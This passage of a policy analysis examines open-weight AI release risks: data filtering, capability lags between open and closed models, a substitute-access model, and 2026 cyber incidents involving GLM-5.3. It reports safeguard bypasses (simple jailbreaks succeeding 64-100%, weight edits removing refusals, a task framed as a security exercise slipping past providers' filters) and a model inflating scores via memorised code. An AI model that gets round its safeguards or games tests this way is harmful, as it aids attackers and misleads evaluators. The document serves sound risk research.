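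Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own rules, without external oversight, and by comparison with other models that keep improving. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. If each developer compares its model with the last release, a developer that tests carefully may take as its baseline a model whose developer did not.

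Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they state an attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and available time before testing. Wallace and colleagues stated several of these, so readers can at least see which attackers the result covers. The result is much weaker evidence about what a government laboratory with a far larger budget could do.

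### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning the answers to dangerous questions instead of training it to refuse them. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They filtered in several stages, so that the checks requiring more computing ran on only part of the data. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

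The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the dangerous topics and about the same as before on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand.

Those earlier defences included "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. One likely explanation is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so an attacker only has to bring it back. With a filtered model, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

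O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for instance by a search tool. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss web access when it simulated attacks using the model. A filter therefore gives less protection when the missing information is easy to find online and the model mainly helps people understand and apply it.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering out harmful material and cutting several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. This suggests that a developer can't assume a filter has worked just because it removed a lot of text. It doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset still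 leaves a model plenty to learn from.

A stricter filter also has drawbacks. The one in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents too, which a company that sells its model to biologists may want to keep. A developer may not discover until the end of a long training run that its filter removed too little or too much, and might have to start again to fix it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, although it uses only a small share of them for each token.

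Filtering seems to work best when the dangerous knowledge belongs to a fairly distinct field. Hacking is harder to separate out, because finding and fixing security holes in a program requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one. Removing all this material would probably also make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

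## Measuring how fast capabilities spread, and how much release causes

Filtering dangerous material out of one open-weight model does little good if another developer soon publishes an equally capable model without the filter. How soon that is likely to happen depends partly on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall between two and ten months. Even an exact figure wouldn't show what would have happened if an open-weight developer had kept its weights private.

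### Timing a single score

To measure a lag, an evaluator picks a test and a score, *s*, then finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that score. The lag is the difference between their release dates:

$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and it scored higher on several tests than any earlier model had. DeepSeek's R1 matched some of those scores 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

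The lag between one pair of models could be a fluke, so evaluators repeat this for many scores on many tests. The measured lag still depends on which models they test. If they miss the first open-weight model to reach a score, the lag comes out too long, and if they miss the first closed one, it comes out too short. They also tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score early by luck.

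The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so its lag can differ by 11 days. The difference used to be much larger for some models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and its release of the largest version's weights.

### Looking back and looking forward

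The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be treated as a backward-looking lag for January 2025 or a forward-looking lag for September 2024. The backward-looking lag is the time back to a closed model as good as the best open-weight model of January 2025, and the forward-looking lag is the wait from September 2024 for an open-weight model as good as o1-preview.

Governments usually want the forward-looking lag, because they want to know when everyone will have the abilities of today's best closed models. But nobody can calculate that lag until an open-weight model catches up, which for o1-preview happened when R1 came out. Averaging the forward-looking lags known so far gives too short a figure, because it leaves out every score that open-weight models haven't reached yet. Evaluators therefore mostly report backward-looking lags, which don't have this problem.

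A lag measured from past models predicts future lags only if open-weight developers keep up their pace. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed unusually large gains in hacking ability in April 2026.

### Five lags for GLM-5.2

Different tests give different lags for the same open-weight model. Evaluators have compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, with at least four closed models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. AISI and CAISI ran their own tests.

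| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Hacking tests, combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| All subjects, combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

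AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. AISI used 70 of these, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts. Its simulated networks require a long series of steps. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

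AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or struggles to follow a long plan. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model it tested, was about five months behind on the short tasks but did worse than a seven-month-old closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the main network.

AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months is lower than the 6 to 10 months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Commey points out that AISI hasn't published the earlier results model by model, so outsiders can't check how much of the drop is due to its choice of models.

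CAISI combined its test results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model that is 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. The method lets CAISI compare models that didn't all take the same tests, although the comparison still depends on which subjects CAISI includes.

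### Public and private tests

The lag also depends on whether developers can see the test. A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private tests found that open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train more on public test questions, or very similar problems, than developers of closed models.

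CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. The model scored 98.6% and 97.8% on two public tests of competition mathematics, slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. But the mathematics tests would show little difference between the models even if nobody had trained on them, because a better model couldn't score much higher.

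Private tests can also make the lag look too long. People who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through independent hosting companies, and a mistake in a host's set-up can lower a score without anyone noticing. Some "private" questions have also passed through closed developers' services, which could have helped those developers' models. The lag on ordinary work could be longer than on either kind of test if closed developers learn more from paying customers, but these comparisons don't measure it.

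### Converting points into months

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January, up from three months and 7 points in its previous analysis. The increase is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores between the two analyses. The score of OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 144 to 147 although the model hadn't changed.

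The index scores are also too uncertain to measure a single open model's lag precisely. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The ranges for other strong models also extend much further up than down, so the scores probably share some errors, and the gap between two models may be less uncertain than either score.

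A gap in points doesn't convert to a lag in months at a fixed rate, because closed models improve in jumps. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models came out more than eight months apart, twice the average lag. An open-weight model that matches a four-month-old closed model can still score far below the leader if closed models have just made a big jump.

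The same lag in months can also mean a larger capability gap when progress is faster. scaling01 says in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long. If the length doubled every eight months, it could handle tasks about 70% as long.

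For some uses, the lag matters less than whether a model is good enough. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk uses the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for usefulness, and thinks open-weight models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. Someone whose model can do a job, such as checking a hospital's software or attacking it, can still do that job after a better closed model comes out.

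### Kimi K3 and its successors

Before Kimi K3, estimates commonly put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 launched 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. scaling01 argues against concluding that K3 is level with these models, although K3's published scores, taken at face value, seem to put it there.

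A single number for the lag is misleading because the lag varies by test. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631 in a ranking of web page design based on people's preferences. No closed model had reached K3's score earlier, so there was no lag. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, K3 solved about 39%, while some closed models solved close to 90%. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both results.

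On hacking, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's main network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On 41 known faults in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never built an exploit that could run arbitrary code, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 on average. The two institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes them as consistent with AISI's earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put K3's overall lag at at least four months, with a median guess of six.

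The most recent comparisons come from Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer whose tracker HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes. Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index, which makes old and new models hard to compare, so Raschka uses a version with a fixed basis. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between the release of the first closed model with at least the same score and the publication of the weights:

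| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

K3's 95-day lag is measured from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. This is consistent with Artificial Analysis (2026), which judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The lags in the table don't fall steadily, since Llama 3.1's lag in 2024 was nearly as short as K3.1 Pro's two years later.

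A lag measured on release day also goes out of date, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score as K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's list, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then a newer closed model, Fable 5.2, had reached 368, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

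K3.1 Pro does better on the main Artificial Analysis index. Willison reports that it scored 55, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1 and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Other recent results can't be converted into a time lag. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult programming projects. That ranking doesn't show how long ago Fable 5's developer reached GLM-5.3's level.

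Mozilla calculated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take the lead in roughly a year. That would be a surprising result from fitted trends, and Mozilla advocates for open models, so the difference in rates deserves more doubt than the lag.

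All these lags apply only to people who can run the best open-weight model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Someone running a model on their own modest hardware can therefore be much more than four months behind.

### What would have happened without a release

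If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2's weights private, people who wanted an open-weight model at least as good would have had to wait 41 days for Kimi K3. By this measure, the counterfactual effect of publishing GLM-5.2 was to give people access about six weeks earlier, even though it trailed closed models by four to seven months. These figures differ because lag compares an open-weight model with an older closed one, while the counterfactual effect depends on the best alternative people would have had without the release.

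Six weeks may underestimate the wait without GLM-5.2. Anyone who could run GLM-5.2 but not K3 would have waited longer. Open-weight developers also learn from each other's releases, so without GLM-5.2 a later model might have been delayed or worse. And if every open-weight developer had withheld its weights, K3's weights would not have been available either.

Government policy could also change how soon the next release comes. According to Inc. Russia, since 16 October 2026 China has required registration before the export of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models. The rule doesn't affect weights that companies had already published. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after the rule took effect, so the rule hasn't stopped such releases altogether.

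Other developers can reach the same level without anyone's weights, as DeepMind did after GPT-3. More recently, Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". The Decoder reports that Moonshot credits K3's design with getting 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same compute. If these claims are right, the companies would have made some of their progress regardless of what others published.

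Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the original model, with no loss of quality. Comparisons of public models would not reveal the theft unless the thief published the model or used it openly. A government that had stolen a leading model could therefore have no lag even while the best open-weight models were six months behind.

### Distillation from closed services

A developer can also distil a closed model by paying to use it, sending it many prompts and fine-tuning its own model on the good answers. This needs only the text that any customer receives, so keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent it.

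In February 2026 Anthropic accused other AI companies of distilling its models without permission. Inc. Russia reports that the accusation became a diplomatic matter in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of training its model on answers from an Anthropic model and of using Nvidia chips covered by American restrictions. According to @IT, the White House also suggested sanctions and banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive then shared a letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed it the day after it was published, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week.

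The letter defended open models and didn't settle whether Moonshot had distilled Claude. The legal position is also unclear. Because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, AI companies usually complain that distillation breaks their terms of service. According to The Decoder, some American supporters of open-weight models now regard distillation as legitimate.

It's harder to say how much distillation contributes. Training on R1's answers considerably improved DeepSeek's version of a Qwen model, but DeepSeek controlled both the teacher and the student. A company that secretly distils a rival's model has to get enough answers without the provider noticing, and it can't collect answers to questions the model refuses.

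The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics may be a sign of distillation. A model trained on another model's outputs might imitate its style on common tasks but do worse on problems that require more ability of its own. thezvi thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and that Moonshot is closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training, which would fit this explanation.

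The same pattern could have other causes. Moonshot may have concentrated on popular programming tests, or had less compute for hard mathematics. A developer can also make a model worse at hacking on purpose, as Moonshot says it did with K3.1 Pro by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. The obvious test is to train one copy of K3's base model with the suspected answers and one without, then compare them. Outsiders can't do this because Moonshot hasn't published its training data.

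How much open-weight developers rely on distillation affects what a closed developer can achieve by being cautious. If they rely on it heavily, delaying a model's public service would delay them too, because they'd have nothing to copy. If they rely mostly on their own research, a delay would give them time to catch up. Either case could produce today's four-month lag.

### Who waits longest

Withholding weights delays only people who have no other way of getting a similar model. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging open models by their marginal risk. Commey extends part of this argument by asking how long each group would have to wait for an alternative. The same release may add little to a state's capabilities but a lot to those of a small charity or a petty criminal.

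Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, will make some effort to find a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse whatever is easily available. Defenders include the many independent people and organisations that maintain and protect software.

The model gives each group a rate, *λ*, at which it obtains an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, distillation and rival releases. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is 1/*λ*, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after time *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). The capability that an immediate release adds for that group, compared with withholding, is then

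$$\Delta C(t) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. If a group is certain to have a substitute by time *t*, the release has added nothing for it by then.

The main result is that if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, and the model is equally useful to both, releasing the weights would add more to the defenders' capability. Without the release, adversaries would have the capability for longer than defenders. The result can reverse if the model is much more useful for attacking. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, and after a year the release has added slightly more to the adversaries' capability.

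### A year for one group, a month for another

Suppose that withholding a model's weights delays a small group by a year on average and a state developer by a month. With time in years, their rates are 1 and 12, and the formula gives the chance that each is still waiting:

| Time since the decision to withhold | Small group | State developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 37% |
| 3 months | 78% | 5% |
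| 6 months | 61% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.0006% |

By the end of the year, withholding makes practically no difference to the state but still affects the small group more than a third of the time. If the group consists of engineers protecting hospitals, withholding has mostly delayed the defence, but if it consists of would-be criminals, withholding has done much of what its supporters hoped for.

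In practice, a release reaches both the engineers and the state. Suppose each month of access lets the engineers add 1 unit of protection and lets the state cause 5 units of harm. Withholding delays the state by a month on average and the engineers by a year, so it prevents 5 units of harm but loses 12 units of protection, and release looks better. If there are also criminals who would wait a year and would cause 1 unit of harm a month, withholding prevents 17 units of harm for the same loss of protection, and withholding looks better. The state is just as fast in both cases, but the ranking changes because the first calculation left out the criminals.

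A developer could instead give selected defenders a head start of a year and then publish the weights. This protects anyone only if the defenders finish installing their protection before an adversary finds a substitute. If installation takes three months on average, *μ* = 4 and the chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

where *τ* is the length of the head start. It comes to 25% against the state and 79% against the criminals. Extending the head start would barely help against the state, which usually finds a substitute before the defenders finish.

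These calculations assume that each group finds its substitute independently, a limitation Commey acknowledges. A rival's open release breaks this assumption because it reaches everyone on the same day. If Moonshot published a suitable model two months after the decision to withhold, the small group's wait would end then instead of after a year, provided it could run the model. The state would probably have found a substitute already. When strong open releases come every few weeks, the difference between the two groups may be smaller than we would expect from their own resources.

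### Choosing a policy in the simulation

Commey also compared four policies in a fuller simulation: keeping control of access, giving defenders a head start, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. The simulation included other benefits of access, everyday misuse, and the lasting harm of being unable to recall the weights. At the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years did best, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Those values are invented, and Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

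To see how much the values matter, Commey ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of them. Publishing with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of these, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These figures aren't probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of combinations when the values could vary a little, but in 32.3% when they could vary a lot, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. Assumptions about the benefits of access and the dangers of a centrally controlled system affected the ranking at least as much as how fast adversaries found substitutes.

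The simulation is therefore more useful for showing what people need to find out than for choosing a policy. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long it takes different defenders to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection.
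4. How many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection comes from having more people involved, and whether a model's abilities are cheaper to turn into attacks or into defences.
6. How often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

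Published lags don't supply the first two, because an open-weight model's release date isn't the date a particular group can use it. A state may have gained access another way months earlier, while a small hospital may still lack the hardware months later. Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when any hosted service starts, when its weights are published, and when each kind of user has it working. Developers already announce the first three, but someone would have to ask users for the fourth.

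## Attackers and defenders after a release

Nobody has measured Commey's six quantities, but events in computer security in the second half of 2026 give a rough idea of a few. A hospital's engineers and a criminal can both want a capable model to list the flaws in the software the hospital runs. The engineers report the flaws and wait for a fix, while the criminal builds an attack.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders can both use the model to look for flaws in software. An attacker can find a flaw independently or work backwards from the published fix, so an organization that uses the software, such as a hospital, is safe from that flaw only if it installs the fix before somebody has a working attack. A model that is good at finding flaws therefore helps defenders at first but can hurt them later, because every fix it leads to opens a new patch gap, the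 period between a fix's publication and its installation.

A lot depends on whether users install fixes faster than attackers build attacks. Suppose a share *s* of machines never gets a fix, and the owners of the rest install it at a steady rate *r* per day. The share still exposed *t* days after the fix comes out is

$$E(t) = s + (1-s)e^{-rt}$$

Suppose a fifth of machines never get the fix, which is an invented figure, and a third of all machines are still vulnerable after a week. Then 68% are exposed after two days and 20% after a month, so an attacker who once needed a month and now needs two days can reach more than three times as many machines. The one-week figure is close to what the security company Wiz measured in October 2026 after an urgent fix for PHP, the programming language behind most websites, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

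### Two weeks before the weights came out

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained the model to find these flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws in source code, slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai hadn't intended the model to improve so much at building attacks. If so, it may be hard to train a model only for defence.

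Scores for finding flaws may overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the code being tested. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect a planted change, but this won't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none.

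During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers, and opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company also installed systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told them he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

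The delay seems to have limited access to the weights more than use of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights were released, lists the model as available through Z.ai's paid service and in subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai's safeguards applied to those customers, but its screening and monitoring didn't come with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model.

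### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests and was published on 29 September, about a month after the weights came out. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and in April it had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because that model had the same kind of cyber ability.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is too small to show which model is better. On a harder private test, GLM-5.3 completed 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed none. In another experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit for Chrome. This took 20 minutes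 of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 in fees.

Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed on Claude models with their safeguards on. They also edited GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the edited model could still do most of its normal work. They concluded that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders benefit too.

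The comparison of safeguards matters most for people who use a hosted copy. Anyone able to edit the weights could also have removed much stronger refusals, so for those people the problem is the release itself, not the quality of Z.ai's safety training. The US government's CAISI agrees that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking, about four months behind leading American systems according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

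These tests took place in isolated environments, and Anthropic's security researchers guided the model in some of them. The tests are good evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do for a skilled person, but they don't show how many attackers will use it or whether those attackers would have failed without it.

### Six versions of Firefox

Xiao and colleagues had already shown that closed models can turn published fixes into exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an open-weight model can do this before users receive the fix.

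When Mozilla adds a security fix to Firefox's public source code, it describes the change there as an ordinary improvement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, explains that Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. Epoch AI told the model to look for fixes that Mozilla hadn't shipped yet. The model then worked out without help which changes mattered for security.

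The goal was a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six browser versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Unlike the Firefox exploits in Xiao and colleagues' study, these had to get past the browser's other defences as well as those of its JavaScript engine.

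The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it seems, because the attacks weren't independent. In the most recent versions, they all combined a flaw revealed by a fix with the same unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 therefore needed more than a published fix to succeed. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this should make later attacks harder. Changing how Mozilla publishes fixes could stop them from revealing flaws, but a model that can find unpublished flaws itself would still be dangerous.

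The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could skip some of this, though it's unclear how much. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success, but doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models.

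None of the providers' safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe it the same way.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software projects keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, ship them sooner, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Outsiders can't review a fix while it is private, so projects lose some of the benefit of public code, but that seems a reasonable trade when the delay is a week or two. The researchers don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

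### Black October

In late October a run of serious disclosures led security workers to call the month "Black October". Hacktron, a company that sells AI-assisted security testing, followed what happened to five of them:

| What became public, 16–23 October | Fixed or blocked | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell | 21 October | Widespread attempts; attackers took over 24 firewalls |
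| A flaw in Brotli, Google's data-compression software | 21 October | The US government lists it as exploited, but few details are public |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server, which people use to stream their own films | Early August | Confirmed attacks from 17 October |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software | 21 October | None reported |
| Eight weak keys at eMudhra, a company that vouches for websites' identities | 17 October | None confirmed |

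PHP2Shell caused the most alarm. PHP's maintainers had known of an underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't treated it as urgent. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers at the security company Calif combined their own expertise with OpenAI's models to build working exploits in early August 2026, and that OpenAI and Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. A Wiz researcher said the problem had gone unaddressed because no human attacker could use it.

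The maintainers had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October. Details leaked on the 20th, and PHP released its fixes the next day, according to *PHP2Shell*, a guide from the security company Pentest-Tools.com. The internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the disclosure, and the number later reached millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Amazon had recorded one attempt on 17 October, before the leak, and couldn't explain how the attacker had got the details.

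The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and 73% of PHP installations were running versions it no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. A week after disclosure, nearly half of the organisations that Wiz had found to be vulnerable still had exposed machines. Organisations can also make mistakes when they try to update. The Linux project Alpine first installed the wrong version of GitLab. After an attempted attack using an earlier GitLab flaw, it installed another update, which still left the flaw open because of how Alpine had packaged the software.

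### Did open-weight models cause it?

Nobody has publicly tied the October disclosures to open-weight models. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Calif used OpenAI's models and Wiz used in-house ones. Hacktron's *php2shell* lists six recent high-profile exploits and credits all of them to researchers with access to leading closed models. Hacktron had not seen a comparable complete attack from an open-weight model.

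Keeping the strongest models closed didn't prevent the October rush. Defenders used those models to find flaws faster than some maintainers and users could deal with them, and every disclosure gave attackers a flaw to try to exploit. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that a rise in reported vulnerabilities doesn't show an equal rise in successful attacks.

Less is known about the attackers' tools. The security company Dream Research investigated the people who took over the 24 firewalls and found signs of AI-assisted software on their server, but no direct evidence that an AI model had written the exploit. Dream had also reported in August that somebody used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent's harness can be open source while its model is closed, so neither finding shows whether the attackers used an open or a closed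 model.

Hacktron tested whether current models could have helped with PHP2Shell. An attack that works on one PHP server rarely works on another without changes, because the details depend on how each server was built. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over six. GLM-5.3 made the exploit work on its own machine but still hadn't made it work on the remote server after more than 20 hours. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't get past the first step.

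This may help explain why millions of attempts led to so few confirmed break-ins. But it is one task, chosen by a company that works with OpenAI, and GLM-5.3 completed part of it. A skilled attacker might be able to complete the rest.

The lack of a known link is also weak evidence, because nobody has records of what people do with private copies of GLM-5.3. Confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, according to the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Some evidence suggests that criminals are interested. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

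### When a closed model refuses to help a defender

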